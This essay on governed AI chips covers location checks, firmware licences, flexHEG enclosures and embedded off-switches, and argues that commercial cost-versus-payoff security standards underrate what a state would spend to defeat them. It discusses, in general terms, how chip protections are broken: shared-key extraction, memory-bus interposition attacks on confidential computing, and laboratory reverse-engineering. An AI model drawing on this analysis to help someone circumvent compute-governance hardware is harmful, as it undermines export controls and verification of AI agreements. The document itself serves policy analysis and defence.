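# Why commercial security economics fails when states value AI compute strategically

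## Governed AI chips and who might tamper with them

A governed chip is an AI accelerator, a processor used to train and run large AI models, with built-in hardware or firmware (low-level software that controls a device) that reports on or limits how its owner uses it. Supporters want such chips to help keep exported chips out of countries barred from having them and, in the longer term, to let rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement about AI. In both cases, the mechanism has to keep working in a facility controlled by someone who may want to disable it. Security engineers usually try to make this kind of attack cost more than it earns. That approach may not work against a state that regards AI computing power as a matter of national security and can spend accordingly.

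An accelerator is a chip that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of these operations. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) calls "the hardware foundation of modern artificial intelligence". Training a leading model takes thousands of them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At the practical rate, one H100 would take roughly 800 years to reach the EU threshold, and 10,000 of them would take about a month.

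AI chips are attractive to govern. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and regulators can count the operations. Only a few companies, chiefly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, can make advanced processors. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them.

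### The main designs

A governed chip may report where it is, measure how much computation it performs, prove what it ran, or stop working without a current licence. Engineers have proposed several ways to build in these functions.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key installed by the manufacturer, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, and in practice nearer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear closer than it is as long as the key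 stays secret.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has done much of the work on this method. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* found a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap. Ansari repeats an estimate of under $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top figure would buy only about 300 accelerators at $40,000 each.

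Under a firmware licence, the chip holds a signed certificate that a regulator or manufacturer must renew. If the certificate lapses, the firmware slows or halts the chip. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that switches on processor features for payment in much the same way. The H100 also has features that a licence could build on: keys fused in at the factory, a start-up sequence that verifies signed firmware, and counters that track operations. But Nvidia built these features for debugging and for keeping cloud customers' data separate, and they do not protect the GPU against physical attack.

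The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world to monitor every instruction and data transfer. Both processors sit inside a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that resists, records or reacts to intrusion. The guarantee processor could count computation, keep verifiable records of the data that went into a training run, and show that certain operations did not take place. If the enclosure detected a break-in, it would erase its secrets and perhaps blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the design, are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip down.

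James Petrie has also designed an off-switch that needs no enclosure. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls some essential logic. Each block counts down a usage allowance and needs a fresh licence to refill it. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its logic and the chip fails. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The hope is that an attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks on every chip. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight, because protection against someone who measures a block's power use or disturbs its voltage also takes up space, as makers of bank cards have found.

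Most mechanisms for governing AI chips are still at the research stage. Ansari reviewed 20 and rated them as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) or speculative. Some have two ratings because their easy and hard versions differ so much.

| Mechanism | Rating in Ansari |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
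| Location checks by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote proof of a chip's state, using existing commercial features | Near-term |
| The same proof, secure against a state that holds the chip | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG records of what a chip ran | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches spread across the chip | Requires R&D |
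| Training runs that start only with several parties' signatures | Speculative |

The mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are thus among the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

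### Attackers

How strong a design must be depends on who attacks it, and Ansari distinguishes three tiers of attacker. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly use software methods, such as altering firmware where the start-up checks are weak, disguising what a chip is computing, or exploiting mistakes in the licence logic. Existing techniques can in principle counter them. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also buy equipment that recovers secrets from a chip's power use or disrupts its operation at a chosen moment, though they can do this only to selected chips. States have specialised laboratories that can open a chip, reverse-engineer it and edit its circuits.

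Ansari also sets different standards for these attackers. For commercial and non-state actors, tampering should cost more than compliance. For states, an attack should leave evidence that inspectors can later find. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material, without claiming to make it impossible. Ansari argues that laboratory attacks do not scale, because opening thousands of chips one by one is "economically implausible" even for a very capable actor. Ansari worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture.

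The judgement about scale is not backed by figures, and what is economically plausible depends on how much the attacker would pay. Besides attacking chips in a laboratory, a state can use every method available to a company. Once found, a flaw in licence software may unlock every chip that runs the same version.

Attackers differ in both skill and willingness to be seen. In cryptography, a covert adversary is one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. An overt adversary breaks the rules openly. A government that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits will probably cheat covertly if it cheats at all, so traces of tampering are a real danger to it. A government that seizes a foreign company's data centre or renounces the agreement is acting openly, so evidence of tampering matters to it only if a penalty follows. Without a penalty, the only obstacle is a chip that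 stops working. A government can also switch from covert to overt cheating within a year.

Some of the trade in smuggled chips is concealed, and some is conducted openly. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer how a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen, however, have sold export-controlled H100s openly.

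### Policy in late 2026

Lawmakers are focused on smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators uncovered. Kondi traced probable routes through university purchases, Southeast Asian ports and an importer with $4.6 billion of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he admitted, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some chips had ended up in China.

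The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors. Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad, so that officials can verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose among several kinds, such as periodic on-site audits and signal-delay checks. A rule due by the same deadline would require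 reports to Commerce when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, and when there is evidence of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might follow about four years after enactment, if the Secretary of Commerce wanted them. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors also come at short notice for this reason.

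Reuters reported that an earlier plan by Representative Bill Foster, who became one of the sponsors of the Chip Security Act, would also have kept unlicensed chips from booting up. The act does not require this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause under which the act may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

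According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026), senators planned in July to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three export-control bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), this was the last approval the bills needed, but Congress had yet to vote on the package.

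Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined ways to track chips in *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. In the interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that they had compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or signal delay, checking whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks passed. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did. Feldgoise added that the delay method has serious limitations, and that how much smuggling it would deter is "unknowable".

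In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

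The company's conduct since then supports Foster's account. On November 30 Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tracking a large fleet is therefore feasible when the operator cooperates. The tool's wide use does not show whether it would hold up against an operator with a laboratory and a reason to cheat.

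For smuggling, the lower standard may be enough. Feldgoise said enforcement aims to "detect and disrupt large smuggling rings", which doesn't require catching every chip. Location checks would supply leads and raise the smugglers' costs. But they can find only chips that are in the wrong place. The US still licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and a location check would correctly show that a licensed H200 there was where it should be, whatever its owner was doing with it.

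Suppose a government holds 100,000 governed chips, each worth $40,000 to a commercial attacker once unlocked, or $4 billion in all. The chips are in a guarded building on its own soil, and the engineers who would work on them answer to the same authorities as the police. A smuggler gives up when there is no profit left. What would deter a government that wants the chips for national power and does not intend to sell them?

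## How commercial security decides what is strong enough

Official security standards apply the smuggler's comparison of cost and payoff to attackers in general. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), or FIPS 140-3, is the US government's standard for devices that store and use secret keys. It states the commercial rule, giving the main goal of a security system as "to make the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff". NIST, the US standards agency that issued it, mentions hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers, but not foreign governments. The standard covers only sensitive but unclassified information.

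### The commercial rule

Suppose an attacker wants to unlock n devices and can gain v from each. The attacker first pays a fixed cost F for engineers, laboratory equipment and sample chips to destroy while looking for a flaw. Each device then needs some further work, such as extracting its individual key, at a per-chip cost m. The cost to break is F + n·m and the total gain is n·v, so the attack does not pay when

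F + n·m > n·v.

Dividing by n gives F/n + m > v, so the fixed cost matters less as the number of devices grows. If finding a flaw costs $50 million, the government with 100,000 governed chips, each worth $40,000 to a commercial attacker, faces a fixed cost of only $500 a chip. The per-chip cost would then have to exceed $39,500 to make the attack unprofitable. For the owner of 100 chips, the same $50 million comes to $500,000 a chip, which is enough to deter an attack by itself.

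If m is at least as large as v, the attack loses money at any scale. Otherwise it breaks even at F/(v − m) devices. In the same example, with a per-chip cost of $10,000, an attacker would need about 1,667 chips to recover the $50 million.

In practice, all of these quantities are estimates. An attack that succeeds with probability p has an expected gain of p·n·v, but the attacker pays the fixed cost whether or not it succeeds. Delay also lowers the expected gain, because the owner may replace the devices before the attack succeeds. A designer can therefore satisfy the rule by limiting what a successful attacker can do with a device, without making the device harder to break.

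### Bank cards and payment terminals

In his university lecture slides *Attacking smartcards*, Erik Poll ranks pay-television cards as having the best "business case" for attack, followed by bank cards and then the SIM cards in mobile phones. Ross Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, that few people bothered to attack SIM cards because someone who broke their own could only charge calls to their own account. An attack was worth so little (v was close to zero) that almost any chip was strong enough. Card makers' customers refused to pay for serious security until about 1995. When Anderson worked at a bank in 1986, a salesman claimed that smartcards must be secure because the machinery to make them cost $20 million. But an attacker does not need a factory, and some of the best tools for examining and altering chips now rent for about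 $100 an hour.

A bank card is worth more, but breaking one exposes only one account. The balance and the spending limit cap the gain, and the bank can cancel the card and issue one with a new key. Poll estimates that a physical attack takes roughly $100,000 of equipment and several weeks of work for a single card. By then the owner will probably have noticed it is missing. The bank can also predict its average fraud losses and insure against them or build them into its fees, so it can tolerate some successful attacks. A thief who only wants money will take it from another bank, or by another method, if that is easier.

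Payment terminals show how much weakness an industry can tolerate on these terms. The card industry's standards council, PCI SSC, issued version 7.0 of its terminal requirements in May 2025, with 59 changes (Malone, 2025, *Just Published*). Yet it has also extended the life of terminals built to version 5. It accepts that older terminals may resist some newer attacks less well, but it granted the extension because technicians and hardware were in short supply and it expected no material increase in risk.

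Sometimes delay is all a company needs. Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, worked only with memory cards and other accessories that contained an approved chip. According to Anderson, rival makers took several years and spent millions of dollars to catch up. Sony could collect royalties on accessories throughout that time.

### Pay television

Satellite television was a harder case. Operators broadcast a signal across much of Europe and gave each subscriber a smartcard that computed the keys to the channels they had paid for. But the operators had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards anywhere else, which created a black market. Anderson calls *Star Trek* a critical factor, since viewers across Europe had watched it on British satellite channels for years until the signal was encrypted in 1993. In Germany it was not legally available at any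 price, and many computer science and engineering students began looking for flaws in the cards. Ireland and Canada had no law against selling forged cards, so hackers there could sell them openly.

The cards often shared one secret key, and anyone who extracted it could make as many copies as they liked. Anderson wrote in 2007 that breaking a good smartcard could take a year and over $1 million, with no certainty of success. But a pirate who succeeded paid that cost only once and could then sell hundreds of thousands of clones, each costing little more than its parts. Spread over 300,000 clones, $1 million is about $3.30 a card, far less than a subscription.

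The operators responded early on by loading each card with spare keys and algorithms. When pirate cards appeared on the market, a broadcast command switched the legitimate cards to the next key, and the pirates' customers lost their service until someone repeated the attack. Each switch made the pirates pay part of their fixed cost again, and cloned cards were worth less because they might stop working at any time. The defence failed when Oliver Kömmerling, a specialist in breaking chips, found a way to read out a card's whole memory, including the spare keys.

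Operators then moved the encryption into specialised circuits. This raised pirates' fixed costs, because they would have to reconstruct the circuits, and the cost of each copy, because their own cards would need more expensive processors. By the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial reverse-engineering laboratories to do the work. Many of these were in Canada, where copying the cards was legal until 2002. Prices have since fallen. By 2019 laboratories in China charged 30 cents for each logic gate, the basic unit of a digital circuit, so a working simulation of a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates cost $30,000. Once an attacker understood one card of a given type, the only cost of cloning another was extracting its memory.

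Better chips helped the operators, but Anderson attributes much of the fall in losses to legal action against pirates and to coordinating it with the technical measures. Pirates also had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit or prison. Legal action worked only where a court had jurisdiction and a law to apply.

A chip's value to an attacker can also rise for years after the manufacturer has fixed its physical defences at the factory. When banks began to confirm payments by text message, the SIM card became a way into people's accounts. Anderson had written in 2007 that this probably did not matter, but by 2020 "SIM swap" fraud was becoming common in the United States. In this fraud, a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to another card, so there is no need to break the chip.

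### Security levels under FIPS 140-3

Few buyers can estimate for themselves what it would cost to break a device, so they rely on certificates. The FIPS 140-3 standard has four levels, which NIST intended for data ranging from low-value administrative records to million-dollar transfers and information that protects lives. The physical requirements below follow summaries by the testing company atsec (2019) and in the chipmaker AMD's *Physical Security*.

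| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | An opaque covering, and traces that reveal tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing and erases unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response across the whole enclosure, with protection against induced faults and abnormal conditions |

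Level 4 is much more than one step above level 3. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the original standard adopted their lowest three and their highest. Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a level 3 device. The IBM 4758, a processor that protected banks' keys, was the first commercial product to reach level 4. Anderson and his students tried hard to break it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware, but they found that a programmer could make the banking software on it leak keys and customers' PINs. The certificate covered only the hardware, and NIST itself warns that meeting the standard does not ensure that a particular device is secure.

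IBM designed the 4758 to stop "funded organisations", the strongest of three classes of attacker it defined in 1991. These organisations could assemble teams of specialists with great financial resources and the best analytical tools. National laboratories belong in this class, but Anderson now also includes commercial competitors and university security teams. A device that keeps out a university team may not keep out a national laboratory.

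### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria (2022), an international method for certifying computer products, comes closer to measuring the effort an attack requires. Evaluators search for ways to break a product and score each one by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. They test the product against an attacker of a chosen strength. If they find a flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit, they record it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass.

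The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the points for smartcards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators score the effort of finding and demonstrating an attack ("identification") separately from the effort of repeating it on another device ("exploitation"). These phases correspond roughly to an attack's fixed cost and per-chip cost. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* uses the same division for larger equipment in protective boxes, and Grant Thornton New Zealand (2025) describes similar scores for payment card readers.

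In a hypothetical attack, a team of experts in several fields takes more than a month to find a flaw, then less than a week to exploit it on each new chip. They use public information, a handful of samples and a machine that costs over €200,000.

| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
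| Access to samples | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 17 | 16 |

The combined score is 33. If evaluators find no easier attack, the product earns the top rating, which starts at 31 points and means that it resists attackers with "High" potential. But suppose every device shares a master key, as in the design that helped the television pirates, and the same team extracts it. ENISA then generally awards no points for repeating the attack, because anyone with the key can do it. The shared key thus lowers the score to 17, and the product gets the lowest rating, "Basic".

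The score measures only the effort an attack takes, not how many devices the attacker wants to unlock or what each is worth, so the owner has to decide whether a "High" rating is high enough. The scale also reaches its maximum well below the level of a national programme. Any attack that takes more than four months gets the highest score for time, so a five-month project and a two-year one would normally get the same points. The most expensive category of equipment is several different machines costing over €200,000 each. An attack that would take too long to be useful, which ENISA generally puts at about three to five years, counts as "not practical", and the product automatically gets a "High" rating against it.

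Evaluations are also small. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. Evaluators may extrapolate from partial results to attacks that would take longer. A "High" rating therefore means that skilled people found no attack below the threshold in a few months of work. They did not try to find out what a state could do with a larger team and several years.

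Under ENISA's formula, an attack on a product with 100,000 units built counts as "not practical" if finding it would take 2,000 or more samples, and the product gets a "High" rating against that attack. This is sensible for smartcards, because a criminal would struggle to collect that many. But a government that already held 100,000 governed chips could destroy 2,000 of them in a laboratory and still have 98% of its fleet.

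Commercial incentives weaken certificates further. Anderson observes that manufacturers can shop around for a lenient laboratory, and that many buyers want proof of due diligence more than security. One smartcard's very high Common Criteria rating covered only its operating system, and the chip underneath had no real defence against physical probing.

### What cloud security leaves out

The commercial technology closest to a governed chip is confidential computing, which protects data while a cloud provider's machine processes it. The protection should hold even if an attacker controls all the other software on the machine. The cloud provider runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The chip can also produce a signed statement, or attestation, that it ran the code the customer requested. According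 to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, companies have used such systems to train proprietary AI models and to protect encrypted chats.

It does not extend to an attacker with physical access to the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks on these systems. Battering RAM and WireTap affected Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use an older type of memory called DDR4. The third, TEE.fail, followed in October and worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The attack also affected AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP.

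TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, which SecurityWeek reports relies on protected virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors to establish trust. The researchers said an attacker could run AI workloads "without any TEE protections", referring to the trusted execution environment (The Hacker News, 2025). The equipment cost less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts. That figure excludes the researchers' time and expertise, but it is still small compared with the value of a $40,000 chip.

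Neither processor company treated the result as a defect it had to fix. Intel said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

Leaving out physical attacks is defensible for a cloud business. The provider guards its own data centres and would lose customers if it tampered with their machines. Most people who want the data are outside the building and would find it easier to attack over the network. With a governed chip, however, the party under suspicion controls the building. Reusing today's confidential computing for governance would therefore leave out the attack that an inspector has most reason to fear.

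Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, require flexHEG, a design that puts a guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure, to resist physical intrusion. They would rely on traces of tampering against covert adversaries and on permanently disabling the chip against overt ones. They also want to avoid a significant burden on AI developers. Their rough guess is that a cost increase becomes significant at 1–2% in typical cases, at 5% if regulations require the hardware, and at 20% if it has high-level support. These limits reflect what data centre owners might accept, and they don't constrain what a government could spend to defeat the hardware.

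## How a state attacker changes the calculation

Under the commercial rule, the example fleet of 100,000 governed chips is secure if unlocking all of it would cost more than its market value of $4 billion. A government that wanted the chips in order to overtake its rivals might pay more than that.

### Strategic value

For such a government, the market gain n·v is the wrong measure of what an attack is worth. The right one is strategic value, V: what the government would give up for the compute because of its effect on national power. A simple model is

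V = Δp × W.

W is what the government would pay for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Δp is how much the unlocked compute raises the government's chance of getting that lead. If the chance is 10% without the compute and 11% with it, Δp is one percentage point. W is higher if the government expects a rival to take the lead otherwise, because it would pay extra to prevent that.

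Suppose W is $1 trillion. If Δp is one percentage point, V is $10 billion, or $100,000 a chip. If Δp is five points, V is $50 billion, or $500,000 a chip. An attack that cost $5 billion would lose money for a commercial attacker but leave this government $5 billion ahead in the first case and $45 billion ahead in the second. These figures are illustrative, and the evidence for both W and Δp is indirect. The table shows how widely V varies with them.

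| W | Δp = 0.1 points | Δp = 1 point | Δp = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which describes the off-switch built from thousands of security blocks, assumes that the main attacker is a non-state group running "a clandestine $1B project". The off-switch is meant to stop such a group from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. That budget comes to $10,000 a chip across the example fleet. Petrie treats a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious case, and notes that it may already have the tools and expertise, and perhaps secret knowledge of weaknesses in the cryptography. A state with these advantages has already paid part of the fixed cost of an attack.

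Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to work on the chips. A team of 5,000 experts at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion a year. That is more than the whole budget of the clandestine project Petrie describes, but only 15% of V if V is $10 billion.

### Why market price stops limiting the gain

A state can pay for an attack out of taxes or borrowing, so unlike a company, it doesn't have to recover the cost by selling what the chips produce. It also cares about its position relative to other states. Compute that helped every country equally might be worth a great deal economically but do nothing for the state's chance of gaining a lead.

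An agreement to limit AI development can therefore make cheating more valuable. If every other country keeps to the limit, a country that breaks it gets further ahead than it would in an open race. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that covert evasion could bring "significant economic or military advantages", which would give governments a strong motive to tamper. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) discusses a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and quickly gives the leading state a massive technological advantage. The paper calls this and the other risks it describes speculative to various degrees. But V depends on what a government believes, so a government that expected such a loop might spend heavily to gain a few months of extra compute.

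Market prices are also a poor measure of what chips are worth to a buyer who isn't allowed to buy them. The US reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and it bars more advanced chips, including the B300. According to Caijing magazine's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), a B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States. Dealers in Shenzhen quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one in April and more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million, on October 10. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that some dealers were asking as much as $3.4 million by late November, five to six times the American price.

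These are asking prices in a market full of fraud. One broker Caijing followed spent two months looking for servers and completed no deals. Still, the same markup would raise the example fleet's price from $4 billion to $20–24 billion.

Elsewhere in Asia, demand for the same chip was weakening. On November 16 the US announced a rule curbing Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers then offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Rents for the chip also fell (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). The rule had changed who could use the chips but not how well they performed.

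A cluster can also be worth far more than its chips would sell for separately. If the chips in the example fleet perform like H100s, at the practical rate of 40% they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. In three months the fleet could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, while a thousand of its chips could perform only about 3 × 10²⁴. If a competitive model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a thousand chips would add almost nothing to a state's chance of a lead, but the whole fleet might add a lot.

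This threshold effect sometimes helps the defender. An attacker who can unlock only a tenth of the fleet may get much less than a tenth of V, so a high per-chip cost can protect the chips by keeping the attack small. Whether it does depends on what the mechanism is meant to prevent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that breaking limits on AI development would require a large number of compromised chips, while a few would be enough to begin breaking rules on how a finished model is deployed or fine-tuned. If a state needed only 100 chips, even a per-chip cost of $1 million would add just $100 million to the cost of the attack.

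### Losses that cannot be insured or reversed

Unlike card fraud, a rival's decisive lead would be a single enormous loss, with no history to base a premium on. No insurer could pay the claim, and money would not restore the losing country's position. Most of the harm would also fall on people who had no say in the chip's design, so a manufacturer that weighed only its own lost sales and legal liability would spend too little on security.

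Regular updates could do for governed chips what key changes did for pay television. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months, for example. This would limit how long an attacker could exploit a software flaw, unless the attacker had also disabled the update requirement. But in three months the example fleet could perform about 30 times as many operations as the EU threshold.

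Locking the chips again would not undo the training. A training run produces a file of numbers, called weights, which a government can copy to other machines as soon as the run is finished. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch a model once its developer has released the weights. The same is true of weights that a state keeps secret, as long as it has enough ungoverned chips to run them. The state would also keep any discoveries it had made with the model.

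### Why a state might spend far less

V is the most a state would rationally spend, and actual spending could be much lower. An attack may fail. If V is $10 billion and the chance of success is 20%, the expected gain is $2 billion, which is less than the example fleet's market value. The attack may also take too long. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. A state that needed four years to unlock its chips might gain very little.

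A rational government would also look for cheaper compute. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes several sources open to Chinese companies: Nvidia chips rented in other countries, smuggled Nvidia chips, licensed H200s and processors made in China. The November rule restricts renting chips in other countries. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports on Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in the US. Smuggling routes can also be large. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, attributes $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to one importer. That is more than the market value of the example fleet, although the figure covers all the company's imports and not only diverted chips.

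Suppose the cheapest alternative would supply equivalent compute for $20 billion, including the cost of any delay. Even if V were $50 billion, the state should pay no more than $20 billion to break the governed chips. In general, the limit is the smaller of V and the cost of the cheapest alternative. Making the chips cost more than that to break would only lead the state to use the alternative.

A state might spend more on breaking the security of the chips it already has if it has few other ways to get them. When a crackdown on smuggling reduced supplies in the spring, the price of some Nvidia servers in China doubled to nearly $1 million, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*, and large technology companies there were scrambling for Huawei's chips. A treaty that covered every advanced chip and factory would leave a state with few other sources, and the better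 the treaty worked, the more the state might spend.

Ministries compete for money as well. Spending $9 billion to gain $10 billion is a poor use of funds if spending the same sum on electricity supply, chip factories or submarines would add more to national power. A foreign ministry may want to preserve an agreement that the defence ministry would like to break. A covert attack can also use only the money and staff that the government can hide. Past programmes are therefore better evidence than V of what states will spend.

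Finally, Δp may be tiny. Unlocking the example fleet would add only 5% to the total of a country that already has 2 million similar chips, and a country far behind might have no realistic chance of a lead with or without the fleet. The gain is probably greatest for a close competitor. If W is $1 trillion, V is less than the fleet's $4 billion market value when Δp is below 0.4 percentage points. The commercial rule is then a reasonable guide again, because ordinary use of the chips is worth more than their effect on the race.

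Δp is also very hard to estimate. No country has gained a decisive lead through AI, so there is no record for estimating how much 100,000 chips contribute to one. An official who wanted the money could defend an estimate of five percentage points about as easily as one of half a point, and the difference would be worth $45 billion.

### The "secure enough" standard

In an appendix on threats, Petrie and Aarne say flexHEG should be secure enough that circumventing it is not worthwhile "for most actors in most circumstances". Besides the hardware, they rely on inspections, intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers to raise the risk of getting caught. How much that risk deters a state depends on the penalties.

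Deterring most violators is a sensible standard for smuggling or domestic regulation, where the total harm is the sum of many separate violations. A mechanism that stops nine smugglers out of ten prevents most of the harm, and the police can concentrate on the tenth. In a contest for a decisive lead, however, a single participant may determine the outcome. Suppose ten governments hold governed chips and the mechanism deters nine of them. If the tenth unlocks its chips and takes the lead, the other nine lose what the agreement was supposed to protect.

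A government that puts a very high value on a lead in AI is more likely than others to pay for an attack, and a great power may have both the motive and the laboratories to carry one out. Even a group with no unusual governments could include one that does not comply. If ten governments decided independently and each had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten complied would be about 60%. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have more reason to cheat itself.

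The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection regime, although Petrie and Aarne cite it as a precedent in which impromptu inspections made secret violations harder. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Most members are not known to have done the same, so the treaty arguably worked for "most actors" while one of the two superpowers ignored it.

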